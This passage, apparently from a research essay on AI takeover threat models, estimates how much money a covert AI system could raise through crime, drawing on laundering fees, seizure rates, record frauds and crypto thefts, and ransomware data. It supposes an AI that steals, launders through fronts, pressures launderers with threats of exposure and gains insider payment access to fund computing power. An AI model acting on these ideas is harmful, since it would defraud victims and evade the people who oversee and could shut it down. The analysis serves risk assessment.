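In the American estimate, retail dealers made $26.1 billion, and Pietschmann and Walker estimated that there were about 680,000 of them. That is an average of $38,400 each, less than the $41,300 they allowed for living expenses, so if every dealer had earned the average, none would have had money left to launder.

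Because dealers' incomes are very unequal, the estimate depends on how they are distributed. It used the sizes of drug seizures as a substitute, assuming that a few dealers earn most of the money just as a few seizures contain most of the cocaine. By this method, 24 percent of retail dealers earned more than the threshold, and their surplus was $13.2 billion, or 51 percent of retail profits. The share for wholesalers in the United States was about 90 percent.

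By the same method, a little over 1,200 of Britain's roughly 24,400 wholesale traffickers earned more than the threshold. Together they had $1.24 billion to launder, or about $1 million each. In the model, the 50th largest trafficker earns $4.7 million.

These numbers depend on uncertain assumptions. Nobody had counted cocaine dealers, so Pietschmann and Walker assumed that American police catch dealers at the same rate as cocaine users, about one in eight a year. Other estimates for the United States ranged from 161,300 trafficking groups to more than a million people. Seizure sizes may also be a poor guide to income, because several investors can own one large shipment and one trafficker can send many small ones.

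### Who needs a launderer

Caulkins and Reuter (2022), in *How much demand for money laundering services does drug selling create?*, estimated a lower share than the UN study did. They modeled the heroin market in British Columbia around 2010, before fentanyl became common. In the model, 10,000 regular users spend $234 million a year, and the price doubles at each step between the importer and the user. Caulkins and Reuter call the numbers fictional, but they based them on research into the local market.

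| Seller | Number | Income after buying drugs, each | Cash spent on living and helpers, each | Left over, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sellers | 1,000 | $117,000 | $100,000 | $17,000 |
| Wholesalers | 100 | $584,000 | $250,000 | $334,000 |
| Importers | 10 | $2.9 million | $500,000 | $2.4 million |

The sellers have $74 million left over, or 32 percent of what users spent. Adding the $29 million that importers owe to foreign suppliers brings the total that might need laundering to 44 percent. Caulkins and Reuter think retail sellers would in practice spend nearly everything they earn, partly because many work part-time or use drugs themselves. They conclude that less than half of drug revenue, and perhaps no more than a quarter, needs professional laundering.

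In this model, an importer at the top of the domestic market can save about 1 percent of total sales in a year. Those sales are of one drug in one province, whereas the argument about AI applies the same percentage to criminal revenue worldwide.

The result depends heavily on how much cash people can spend. If everyone in the model spent half as much, the share that might need laundering would rise from 44 to 72 percent, above the UN study's 62 percent for cocaine. Much of the disagreement between the two studies could therefore come from their assumptions about living expenses. Caulkins and Reuter cite research on 70 Canadian dealers who made between C$480,000 and C$2 million a year and spent most of it on extravagant living.

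If the model's sellers and their assistants could earn $40,000 a year in lawful work, their time would be worth only $54 million of the $234 million. The paper attributes most of the rest to compensation for the risk of prison and violence. An AI that didn't need this compensation could keep it as profit, as long as human sellers still set the price.

### What launderers charge

In *Name Your Price*, Nazzari and Favarin examined 88 large criminal cases in the United States between 2007 and 2024. The median laundering fee was 8 percent of the amount laundered. It was 7 percent for drug money and fraud, but 26 percent for cybercrime, the category closest to what an AI might do. The cybercrime figure rests on few cases. An earlier version of the study, cited by Ferwerda, had only nine.

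Ferwerda warns that these fees are hard to compare because some pay for a complete job and others for a single step, such as moving cash across a border. If drug money needs four steps at 7 percent each, the total cost is 25 percent (1 − 0.93⁴), about the same as the fee for cybercrime, which looks much higher. In an example from Caulkins and Reuter, the single step of getting Colombian cocaine smugglers' proceeds from the Netherlands back to Colombia cost well over 10 percent and perhaps 15 percent, and the money still had no lawful explanation when it arrived.

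The fee also leaves out costs paid to others. If a launderer passes money off as an American company's profit, the company has to pay 21 percent of it in federal tax. With a 7 percent fee on top, $100 becomes about $73, before the company's own running costs. The 15 percent in the worked example is therefore probably too low for a large sum that has to appear legitimate if its origin is investigated. At 30 percent, the gang's $459 million would fall to $378 million.

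Criminals pay such prices because they can do little with large sums otherwise. Ferwerda argues that beyond a certain amount, unlaundered proceeds are almost worthless for lawful purchases because spending them attracts too much suspicion. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* similarly distinguishes the price of laundering from its value to offenders, who get money they can use and worry less about confiscation.

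Many offenders avoid paying a professional by laundering the money themselves. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study of Canadian cases from the 1990s in which seven out of eight involved self-laundering, though up to a quarter also involved a professional. Levi and Reuter also thought self-laundering was the usual method. But the evidence comes from people who were caught, and professionals may be better at avoiding detection.

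Laundering may be getting cheaper for some kinds of money. *Inside the Cartels and Chinese Money Laundering Networks Driving Criminal Economics* (2026), from the Institute for Financial Integrity, describes Chinese networks that offer drug cartels competitive prices, fast service and sometimes guaranteed delivery. They can do this because they serve both cartels that want to get rid of dollars and Chinese citizens who want dollars abroad. The institute puts capital flight from China at $516 billion a year, so these networks are unlikely to run short of buyers.

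### Losses to seizure and theft

Governments recover very little of the money. Pietschmann and Walker found records of $3.1 billion seized in money laundering cases in 38 countries in 2010 or the latest available year, about 0.2 percent of their estimate for global laundering. North America accounted for more than 80 percent of that sum, so the rest of the world recovered less than $0.6 billion. The rate would be only 0.4 percent even if criminals had laundered half as much as the study estimated.

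Police are much better at seizing drugs. They seized more than 40 percent of the world's cocaine, but much of it was near its source, where it is cheap, so traffickers lost only about $7 billion, or 8 percent of retail sales. A trafficker's s in the formula can therefore be tiny even when drug seizures add noticeably to c.

The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime also concluded, at its October 2026 summit, that recorded confiscation "stays small". The best recent figure for online fraud is higher than 0.2 percent, but the FBI still froze only about 4 percent of reported fraud losses in 2025. It froze 59 percent of the money it tried to stop, so when victims report a payment quickly enough for the FBI to act, the thief has a fairly good chance of losing it.

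According to Asia Times, laundering through centralized cryptocurrency exchanges has declined steadily while Chinese-language laundering networks have grown, possibly because exchanges can freeze funds.

An average seizure rate is a poor predictor of what one actor with a very large sum would lose. Ferwerda expects losses to asset recovery to rise with the amount laundered, and investigators have far more reason to search for a billion dollars than for a street dealer's savings. The losses can also be all or nothing. Suppose an actor is saving for a data center and has a 10 percent chance each year of losing all its savings. The average annual loss is 10 percent, but the chance of avoiding seizure for five years is only 59 percent.

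Theft by other criminals adds to the risk, and the victims can't go to court. Low-level drug dealers are attractive targets for robbers because they carry cash. Ferwerda notes that some online services that promise to launder cryptocurrency are scams that keep the customer's coins. The 0.2 percent figure doesn't include either kind of loss.

### Which costs an AI would avoid

Wages are the clearest saving. The Chicago gang spent 30 percent of its revenue on wages, and its leader kept another 27 percent. An AI that did all the work and had no desire for personal luxuries could in principle have kept both shares, or 56 percent of revenue before laundering. This only compares costs, since an AI without a body could not sell crack on a street corner. In ransomware, an AI that could both write the software and carry out the attacks would not have to share each payment.

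An AI would spend some of the saving on computing power, which is an operating cost for it as wages are for a gang. It might also have to buy stolen data or access to victims' systems, and pay people to do anything that requires a physical presence or a legal identity. Those people would still want compensation for the risk of prison.

Laundering could become cheaper. Participants at the Global Coalition's summit reported that AI is defeating the identity checks banks run on new customers, so an AI might manage more of the process itself. It could also delay laundering by reinvesting its proceeds in crime, since the same participants described criminals renting fraud kits, laundering services and AI agents from one another. But it would need clean money to buy from a supplier that asks where the money came from.

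An AI might have little leverage over a launderer when it did need one. Ferwerda describes criminals who control launderers by threatening violence or exposure. An AI could threaten exposure, but it would have to hire someone to carry out violence. Launderers also worry that an investigation of a customer can lead to them. Few customers would pose a greater risk than an AI that governments were trying to shut down, so the fee could be well above the 26 percent for ordinary cybercrime.

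The table applies the formula to $1 billion of revenue under different assumptions. The rates are again illustrative, though some draw on the evidence above. The favorable case for an AI uses the 7 percent laundering fee for fraud and a 4 percent loss based on the FBI's freezes. The unfavorable case uses the 26 percent fee for cybercrime and assumes that computing and human helpers cost as much as a gang's operations.

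| Actor | Operating costs | Laundering | Seizure and theft | Left to invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gang that spends half of what remains | 40% | 15% | 10% | $230 million |
| AI with the same costs but no living expenses | 40% | 15% | 10% | $459 million |
| AI, favorable case | 10% | 7% | 4% | $804 million |
| AI, unfavorable case | 40% | 26% | 20% | $355 million |

In the favorable case, the AI has three and a half times as much to invest as the human gang from the same revenue. Even with no costs, it would keep only the original $1 billion, a little over four times the gang's amount. Any larger advantage would require taking in more money than human criminals do.

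## Finding the most that single frauds and thefts have yielded

The table lists ten of the largest known frauds and thefts, with figures from courts, bankruptcy trustees and blockchain analysts. Amounts are in dollars, not adjusted for inflation. "Obtained" means the amount the perpetrators got control of, even if they later lost it or paid it out.

| Case | Headline sum | Actually obtained | Time taken | Perpetrator's position | Share recovered | How it ended |
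|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance (crypto exchange) | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion in crypto, little of it turned into cash so far | Five months of preparation, four hours of theft | Outside hackers, North Korean according to the FBI | About 45% frozen or seized | Pursuit still under way |
| Bybit (crypto exchange) | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion in crypto | Weeks | Outside hackers, North Korean according to the FBI | About 4% frozen after two months | Thieves still free |
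| Madoff (investment fund) | $65 billion | $17.5–20 billion, mostly paid to other customers | At least 16 years | Respected Wall Street broker | Roughly three quarters or more | Confession in 2008, 150-year sentence |
| Saigon Commercial Bank | $27 billion | $12.5 billion | About ten years | The bank's hidden majority owner | A small part by the end of 2024 | Death sentence in 2024; Vietnam later abolished that penalty for embezzlement |
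| FTX (crypto exchange) | $11 billion | $8 billion from customers, $3 billion from investors and lenders | Three and a half years | The exchange's founder | All of customers' claims, at 2022 prices | Collapse in 2022, 25-year sentence |
| 1MDB (Malaysian state fund) | $4.5 billion | About $4.5 billion, split among several people | Six years | A prime minister and a financier close to him | More than half, counting settlements with banks | Prime minister in prison, financier in flight |
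| OneCoin (fake cryptocurrency) | $4 billion | $4 billion, about a third of it spent on commissions and other costs | Two to three years | The founders | Little | One founder vanished, the other got 20 years |
| Prince Group (Cambodian conglomerate) | $15 billion | Unknown; the bitcoin was worth about $3.5 billion in 2020 | At least five years | The group's chairman | All of the headline sum, which is itself a seizure | US charges in 2025, arrest in 2026 |
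| Suharto (Indonesia) | $15–35 billion | Unknown | 31 years | President | Very little | Resignation in 1998, no conviction |
| Abacha (Nigeria) | $2–5 billion | Probably most of it | Under five years | Military ruler | Perhaps half or more | Death in office in 1998 |

The figures for the two rulers are much less reliable than the rest. They are unaudited ranges that Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, published in 2004. The Suharto family also owned companies that did real business, so it's hard to say how much of its wealth was looted.

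### Madoff's $65 billion

Bernard Madoff's fund was a Ponzi scheme. He told customers that he was investing their money in shares, but he kept it in a bank account and used new deposits to pay anyone who wanted to withdraw.

A small invented fraud shows the problem with the headline figure. Ann deposits $100. A year later, her statement shows $110, and Bob and Carol deposit $100 each. Ann then withdraws her $110. After another year, Bob's and Carol's statements show $110 each, and then the fraud collapses.

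| What we count | Amount |
|---|---|
| All deposits | $300 |
| Balances on the final statements | $220 |
| Money that Bob and Carol paid in and lost | $200 |
| Cash the fraudster still has | $190 |

The first correction lowers the $220 to $200, because the last $20 existed only on paper. The second lowers the $200 to $190, because Ann left with $10 of other people's money. Both corrections become very large after decades of invented profits and withdrawals.

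Customers' statements showed about $65 billion when Madoff confessed in December 2008. The money they had paid in and never got back was somewhere between $17.5 billion and $20 billion, depending on which customers are included, so at least $45 billion had never existed. (A court also ordered Madoff to forfeit $170 billion, which was roughly everything that had passed through the fraud's main account over the years. That figure counts the same dollars again each time a customer withdrew and redeposited them.)

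Madoff's account held only a few hundred million dollars at the end, so nearly all of the $17.5 billion lost must have gone to customers who withdrew more than they had put in. One of them, the investor Jeffry Picower, had taken out $7.2 billion more than he deposited, which his estate later returned. Madoff and his wife listed household assets of about $826 million, most of which was a guess at the value of the family firm, so Picower got more money out of the fraud than Madoff did.

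The amount a fraudster keeps can still understate what the fraud could have paid for. Madoff's account held more than $5 billion at one point in 2008. He kept the money there to meet withdrawals because he wanted the scheme to continue, but someone who wanted to make one large purchase could have emptied the account and let the fraud collapse. For the argument about AI, I would put the useful yield of Madoff's fraud at about $5 billion, a thirteenth of the headline figure.

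FTX comes closest to being an example of such spending. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, used customers' deposits for loans, property, political donations and investments, including a stake of about $500 million in the AI company Anthropic. The bankruptcy estate later sold that stake for about $1.3 billion, which helped customers recover the full 2022 value of their accounts.

### What the Binance thieves have to spend

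Stolen cryptocurrency also has a paper value. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) gives three estimates of the loss: $6.34 billion from Binance, and $6.36 billion and $6.43 billion from two analytics firms. The estimates differ because each source used its own method to value the coins.

How much of it the thieves can use matters more. By November 20, companies and governments had frozen or seized $2.85 billion, and another $2.35 billion was still in addresses that the analytics firm Elliptic links to the theft. The rest of Elliptic's total, about $1.2 billion, has gone elsewhere. Elliptic saw few signs that the attackers had converted the money into usable cash. On November 23, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) put the amount frozen, seized or returned at over $2.9 billion.

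Much of the reporting on "recovery" describes something other than getting stolen money back. *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026) describes the exchange's return to normal service. Binance had replaced its customers' coins using its own money and insurance funds, which moved the loss from the customers to Binance but took nothing back from the thieves. Freezing stolen funds doesn't return them to the victim either, as Radar Digital points out, but it stops the thief from using them just as returning them would.

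The thieves may already have been paid. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, quotes the researcher Michael Barnhart, who says that TraderTraitor usually passes its loot straight to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, leaving them with the risk of freezes. If the launderers expected to lose 45 percent of the coins, they would have paid at most 55 cents on the dollar, or about $3.5 billion, before taking any profit. If they also took 26 percent of that, the median fee for laundering cybercrime money, North Korea would get about $2.6 billion. It could have received more if the launderers expected smaller losses, and has probably received much less so far if it still holds the coins in the linked addresses.

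The Prince Group's $15 billion is even further from being anyone's income, because it was the value of 127,271 bitcoin when American prosecutors announced the forfeiture in October 2025. The same coins appear to have disappeared from a mining pool in December 2020, in what looks like a theft from the group itself, when they were worth about $3.5 billion. At about $64,500 per coin, the price implied by Elliptic's figures for November 2026, they would be worth $8.2 billion. The main evidence of what the group earned from fraud is an alleged boast of $30 million a day in 2018.

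### Outsiders, insiders and rulers

The Binance hackers took the money quickly, but they had begun in June and first spent months getting into employees' computers, according to the exchange's own account in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Even so, no fraud in the table yielded close to $6.3 billion in five months.

The insiders and rulers took money at a fairly similar pace.

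| Case | Average obtained per year |
|---|---|
| FTX | $3.1 billion |
| OneCoin | $1.3–2 billion |
| Saigon Commercial Bank | $1.3 billion |
| Madoff | $1.3 billion at most |
| 1MDB | $0.8 billion |
| Suharto | $0.5–1.1 billion |
| Abacha | $0.4–1.1 billion |

The biggest totals grew so large mostly because the perpetrators kept going for longer, which depended on their position. Madoff had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, and regulators did not properly follow up the warnings they received about his fund. Truong My Lan, the property developer behind the Saigon Commercial Bank case, secretly controlled more than 90 percent of the bank's shares and had it lend to companies she also controlled. A bank with an independent owner would have stopped lending long before it had lost $12.5 billion. Suharto and Abacha controlled the police and the courts.

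An AI system acting secretly would find it harder to gain these positions than to carry out a hack. It can't be chairman of a stock exchange, and it would need a person or company as a front to own a bank. But people can also trust the software itself. According to The Straits Times, the tools that the Binance hackers misused included one of the exchange's internal AI tools. A company that lets an AI system approve payments has given it an insider's access without the decades Madoff needed to earn it. The victims would probably notice sooner than Madoff's did, since the AI couldn't rely on a reputation like his to explain away missing money.

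Rulers could loot their states because they already had power, so the billions they stole are poor evidence of what an actor could raise to gain power.

### What a record maximum proves

A record case proves that a sum of that size is possible, but it doesn't set an upper limit. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* described the theft of $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025 as the largest cryptocurrency heist in history. An upper limit based on that theft would have been too low by a factor of four within two years.

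Some quantities do have records that work almost as limits. If we measure the heights of a million adults and then find someone taller than all of them, the difference will be a few centimeters. Thefts are different because their sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme cases are rare but not nearly as rare as they are for height, and a few of them account for much of the total. The Pareto distribution mentioned earlier for fraud losses has this property. With it, once a theft has broken the record, the chance that it is at least r times the old record is:

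chance = 1 ÷ r^a

The value *a* measures how quickly thefts become rarer as they get larger. For American household wealth, it is about 1.3. Nobody knows the right value for thefts, so the table uses three different values.

| The new record is at least | a = 1 | a = 1.3 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the old one | 50% | 41% | 25% |
| Four times | 25% | 16% | 6% |
| Ten times | 10% | 5% | 1% |

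A fourfold jump like the one from Bybit to Binance is therefore not surprising unless a is fairly high. Based on the same table, if hackers break Binance's record, there is perhaps a 5 to 10 percent chance that they take $63 billion or more.

These chances apply only to a theft that has already broken the record, and most thefts don't. If conditions stay the same, the 500th theft has a 1 in 500 chance of being the largest so far. An actor that attempts far more thefts than anyone before has more chances at a very large one, so its largest success should be larger. When a is 1, ten times as many successful thefts would typically make the largest one about ten times as large.

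The record also includes only discovered cases. I doubt this matters much for thefts from exchanges, because customers soon try to withdraw their coins, but a well-connected embezzler or ruler could have taken more than anyone in the table without being found out.

### The size of the pool

The formula errs in the other direction because it has no upper limit. Thieves can't take more than the assets they can reach, and few pools of assets contain $63 billion. About 20 million bitcoin exist, worth roughly $1.3 trillion at November's price, but they belong to many owners with separate keys. The Straits Times account describes coins taken from five wallets connected to the internet, and exchanges generally keep most of their holdings offline.

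Banks hold far more money than crypto exchanges, but a bank can often stop or reverse a payment. In 2016 hackers ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. Payments of $101 million went through, and $20 million of that soon came back from Sri Lanka. The thieves got away with $81 million, less than a tenth of what they had tried to take, even though the account held enough to cover the full amount.

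A large theft can also reduce the value of what the thieves took. CSIS reports a 20 percent fall in the price of bitcoin around the Bybit theft, although other news was moving the market at the time. Someone who stole a tenth of all bitcoin and tried to sell it would get much less than a tenth of $1.3 trillion.

### The reaction to a huge theft

The Binance theft drew a response that few victims of a $50,000 fraud could expect. The US Secret Service worked with companies to freeze coins within minutes. The FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses, and Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that it asked exchanges and other crypto businesses to block them. The FBI has since seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen crypto, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing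 order for stolen crypto* reports that the courts of Abu Dhabi also issued a worldwide freezing order.

The share frozen was unusually high. Blockchain.News' *Binance Research* (2026) cites estimates from two security firms that victims or the authorities recovered 8 to 13 percent of stolen crypto in 2025. Binance's researchers had a reason to pick numbers that make crypto look well policed, but these estimates are still far below 45 percent. For Bybit, the share frozen after two months was about 4 percent. This pattern fits Ferwerda's expectation that losses to asset recovery rise with the sum.

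I wouldn't rely heavily on that comparison, because the two exchanges lost different coins. The Bybit thieves took almost entirely ether and related tokens, which have no central issuer. The Binance thieves also took stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, and one issuer blocked $823 million. A thief who took only bitcoin or ether would have avoided freezes by issuers. Greig reports that several crypto platforms also argued that they were decentralized and could not block anyone's transactions.

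The reaction to the Bybit theft did not prevent the Binance theft. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group for both, and Binance had already blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 before one succeeded. North Korea, which denies the Binance theft, can ignore arrest warrants, and governments have little left to sanction. Warrants might not deter an AI system either, but a theft that led investigators to the computers it runs on could get it shut down. North Korea, by contrast, keeps its hackers and its territory after each failure.

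### One actor running many schemes

North Korea also provides the best evidence of what one actor can collect from many thefts. Chainalysis, cited by Greig, attributes more than $13 billion of losses from 2021 through 2026 to suspected North Korean hacks, an average of over $2 billion a year. That yearly average is about what the more lucrative frauds in the table yielded. In 2026, suspected North Korean hacks accounted for almost 90 percent of all crypto hack losses, according to Chainalysis.

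The Binance theft accounts for nearly half of the $13 billion, and the Binance and Bybit thefts together account for about 60 percent. Without Binance, the average falls to a little over $1 billion a year. The average loss per attack has risen from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, but it would take 34 thefts of $185 million to equal the Binance theft. How much an actor took from many schemes would therefore depend mostly on whether one of them hit a very large pool of funds.

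Running more schemes also makes a steady income more likely, provided that they fail independently. If an actor runs 50 independent schemes, each with a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But if all 50 rely on the same software flaw or the same launderers, a single discovery can end them all. Copies of one AI system would probably share habits that investigators could learn to recognize, so their schemes might be less independent than those of 50 unrelated gangs.

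An actor that had committed all eight frauds and thefts in the first table, and obtained everything in the third column, would have taken about $63 billion before any costs, freezes or payments to earlier investors. This total uses $3.5 billion for the Prince Group and the higher figure for Madoff. Taking that much would have required decades and access to very different positions, including those of a Wall Street broker, a Vietnamese property developer and a Malaysian prime minister.

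For an AI system about as good at theft as North Korea's hackers, $2 billion a year before costs seems a fair central estimate. In a very good year it might steal $10 billion. North Korea's best year is 2026, when the three largest thefts attributed to it, from Binance, the platform Bitget ($387 million) and KelpDAO (nearly $300 million), totaled about $7 billion. A system much better than human hackers could exceed both estimates, but we can't tell from the human record by how much.

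## Deciding whether labor or victims limit criminal revenue

Past thefts by humans aren't enough to predict how much more an AI system would steal, because that depends on what limits criminal income. One possible limit is a shortage of skilled workers. Few people can break into a company's network or keep up a false friendship for three months, and those who can need to sleep and be paid. If this labor hypothesis is right, cheap AI labor should multiply criminal revenue.

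Under the victim hypothesis, something other than labor limits criminal revenue. Criminals may lack people who will pay, buyers for illegal goods or banks that will move the money, or the police may react before the criminals can expand. More labor would then mostly spread the same revenue over more attempts.

### Ten times the attempts, twice the revenue

A simple model separates the two:

revenue = attempts × success rate × average take

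Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, 10 percent succeed, and each success brings in $10,000. AI then makes labor so cheap that attempts rise tenfold.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Average take | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Only labor was scarce | 10,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Success falls by four fifths | 10,000 | 2% | $10,000 | $2 million |
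| Only victims were scarce | 10,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $1 million |

In the third row, making ten times as many attempts only doubles revenue. If this pattern continued, a hundred times as many attempts would raise revenue fourfold, and a thousand times as many would raise it eightfold. In general, revenue would be proportional to attempts raised to the power b, where b is about 0.3 in this row, 1 if only labor is scarce, and 0 if only victims are scarce.

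The model describes all criminals together, and a single actor's revenue can grow much more than the total. If human gangs make the first 1,000 attempts in the third row and an AI system makes the other 9,000 with equal skill, the AI collects $1.8 million and the gangs' income falls from $1 million to $200,000. The victim hypothesis limits total criminal revenue but leaves open how much of it one actor could take from the others, so it does not refute the argument about AI, although doubters sometimes treat it as if it did.

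### More ransomware attacks, the same money

Ransomware is the best case to examine because researchers have rough figures for all three parts of the formula. The payment data comes from the blockchain. Attack counts come mostly from leak sites, where gangs name victims to pressure them, or from banks' reports to FinCEN.

| Year | Payments | Attacks compared with a year earlier | Share paying, Chainalysis | Share paying, Coveware |
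|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | up 25% (FinCEN) | 72.2% | |
| 2024 | $892 million | down 2% (FinCEN) | 63.8% | 28% early in the year |
| 2025 | $820 million (first estimate) | up 50% (leak sites) | 28.8% | 23% in the third quarter |
| 2026 | not yet known | up 6% in the first half (leak sites) | not yet known | just over 20% in the third quarter |

Computing reported the Chainalysis rates. The earlier Coveware rates come from Paganini's *Ransomware payments hit record low* (2025). The count for 2026 is Bitdefender's, reported in Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

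Putting the change from 2024 to 2025 into the formula gives:

1.5 (attacks) × 0.45 (share paying) × 1.36 (average payment) = 0.92 (revenue)

The 1.36 is calculated from the other numbers rather than measured separately. On these figures, criminals attacked 50% more victims, but about a third fewer victims paid, and the gangs received slightly less money. The founder of eCrime.ch, which supplied the attack count, told Chainalysis that attackers seem to be "working harder for diminishing returns".

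The payment rates are less reliable than the totals. Chainalysis's rate for 2024 is more than twice Coveware's, partly because the two firms measure different groups of victims. Leak sites are also a poor source for counting attacks. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* warns that some claims are false and that several groups reposted old victims or copied names from rivals' sites. If fake claims grew in 2025, attacks rose by less than 50 percent and the payment rate fell by less than reported.

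A small sample from one negotiating firm, which doesn't rely on leak sites, shows the same pattern. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that GuidePoint handled 18 negotiations in the third quarter of 2025 and 29 a year later. The share of clients who paid fell from half to just under 21 percent, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. That works out to nine payments totaling about $2.2 million in the first quarter studied and six totaling about $1.9 million in the second. Criminals therefore got 11 percent less from 61 percent more cases, though six payments are too few to prove much on their own.

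The main evidence against a falling payment rate comes from Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT leaders whose organizations had been attacked. Sophos found that 48 percent of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the average of the past four years. Attackers encrypted data in only 56 percent of cases, so if no other victims paid, the rate for all attacks would be 27 percent, close to the level other sources report. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites a similar finding from Verizon that 69 percent of victims refused to pay. Sophos differs from the other sources on the trend, and its steady rate would fit the labor hypothesis better.

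### Why victims stopped paying

Coveware's account of why victims refuse to pay suggests how more criminals could lower everyone's success rate. A gang that has stolen data sells a promise to delete it, and victims have learned that such promises are unreliable. When police took down the LockBit group in 2024, they found data that the group had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a June 2026 case in which somebody reportedly paid a ransom after a data theft from the software company Klue, and a second criminal group turned out to have samples of the same data. In that quarter, only 15 percent of victims paid when criminals had stolen data without encrypting anything.

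When an extortion gang breaks its word, later victims become less willing to pay any gang. An AI system that was very good at breaking into networks would face the same distrust. It might build a reputation for keeping its word, but victims couldn't check whether it had deleted their stolen data or easily tell it apart from human imitators.

The history of the gang Cl0p fits this explanation well. Cl0p has run five campaigns, each time stealing data from many customers of one software product and then trying to extort them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, and that Cl0p probably earned tens of millions of dollars from it. The later campaigns brought weaker results, even though the gang had more practice.

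The falling price of access to company networks is further evidence that ransomware gangs are not limited by the number of attacks they can attempt. Some hackers specialize in breaking into companies and selling the access. The Record reports that the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and that Chainalysis traced only $14 million of payments to these sellers in 2025. Ransom payments were almost 60 times as large. If a shortage of access had been limiting ransomware, a price drop of more than two thirds should have sharply increased revenue. However, the cheap access is often of poor quality, and full control of a large company's network still costs much more.

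Other evidence suggests the opposite. FinCEN's data, summarized in the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026), show that payments rose by 77 percent in 2023 while incidents rose by only 25 percent. In 2024 payments fell by a third although incidents barely changed, possibly because American and British police had acted against two large groups. Revenue had room to grow in 2023, but the number of attacks explains little of the change in either year, and enforcement seems to explain more of the 2024 fall than any shortage of labor does.

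Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes an example that better supports the hypothesis that labor limits criminal revenue. In the summer of 2025, the Akira group attacked medium-sized companies in record numbers, and a higher-than-average share of its victims paid. Its demands were lower, but its success rate did not collapse as it attacked more companies.

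Coveware's recent figures are also consistent with a rise in criminal revenue in 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, 23 percent of victims paid, and the average payment was $377,000, so criminals received about $87,000 per case. A year later, just over 20 percent paid, but the average payment was $1.03 million, so criminals received more than $200,000 per case. The average is volatile. It was $1.88 million in the previous quarter, a peak that Coveware attributes to a few large payments, many of them from law firms targeted by the Silent Ransom group. That group's extortion was the most labor-intensive of 2026, because it relies on telephone calls and sometimes office visits, and it was also among the best paid.

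### Crimes in which labor was already cheap

AI is not the first technology to make criminal attempts almost free. Bulk email did so decades ago, and computer scientists measured the result.

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated part of a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They redirected links in some of the messages to their own copy of an online pharmacy, where no sale could go through. Over 26 days, nearly 350 million messages advertised the pharmacy.

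| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The purchases would have been worth $2,732, or about $100 a day. The researchers saw only about 1.5 percent of the network, so they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign averaged around $7,000 a day over the period, and perhaps earned $3.5 million a year. The data cover one campaign in one month of 2008, and 28 buyers are too few for a precise rate. Still, the spammers could already send as many messages as they liked, but too few arrived and too few recipients bought anything. AI could make the messages more persuasive, which affects the last two rows, but it can do little about the cost of the first.

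Spammers also need a bank to accept their customers' card payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed links from about three months of spam and bought some of the goods. Three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software in the study. A thousand new spammers would have needed accounts at the same few banks, and losing one bank would have hurt all of them at once.

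Ransomware gangs avoid this constraint by taking payment in cryptocurrency, and an AI system could do the same. The bottleneck is now the exchanges, stablecoin issuers and launderers that turn the coins into something spendable.

Herley and Florêncio (2008) gave the most direct theoretical argument for the victim hypothesis in *A Profitless Endeavor*, a paper about phishing. They compared phishers to boats fishing in a lake open to everyone. Each boat gains by fishing harder, but the lake holds only so many fish, so its extra catch leaves less for the others. New boats keep arriving until the average crew earns no more than it could in another job. Similarly, making phishing easier attracts more phishers but doesn't increase the number of victims.

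A single AI system running thousands of copies would have a reason to stop before its copies competed for the same victims, whereas independent gangs can't coordinate that restraint. The AI would gain little by stopping, however, if human criminals with similar tools kept targeting those victims.

Illegal drugs are a simpler case, because users' spending shows the demand. The 1,000 retail sellers in Caulkins and Reuter's model of British Columbia earned $117,000 each. If another 1,000 joined them and users spent no more, each would earn $58,500. Cheaper labor could even reduce total revenue. If lower wages halved the price of a drug and users bought 40 percent more of it, they would spend 30 percent less. Street sellers in the Chicago gang already worked for $3.30 an hour, so expensive labor can't have limited the branch's revenue to $32,000 a month.

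### Why most attempts earn nothing

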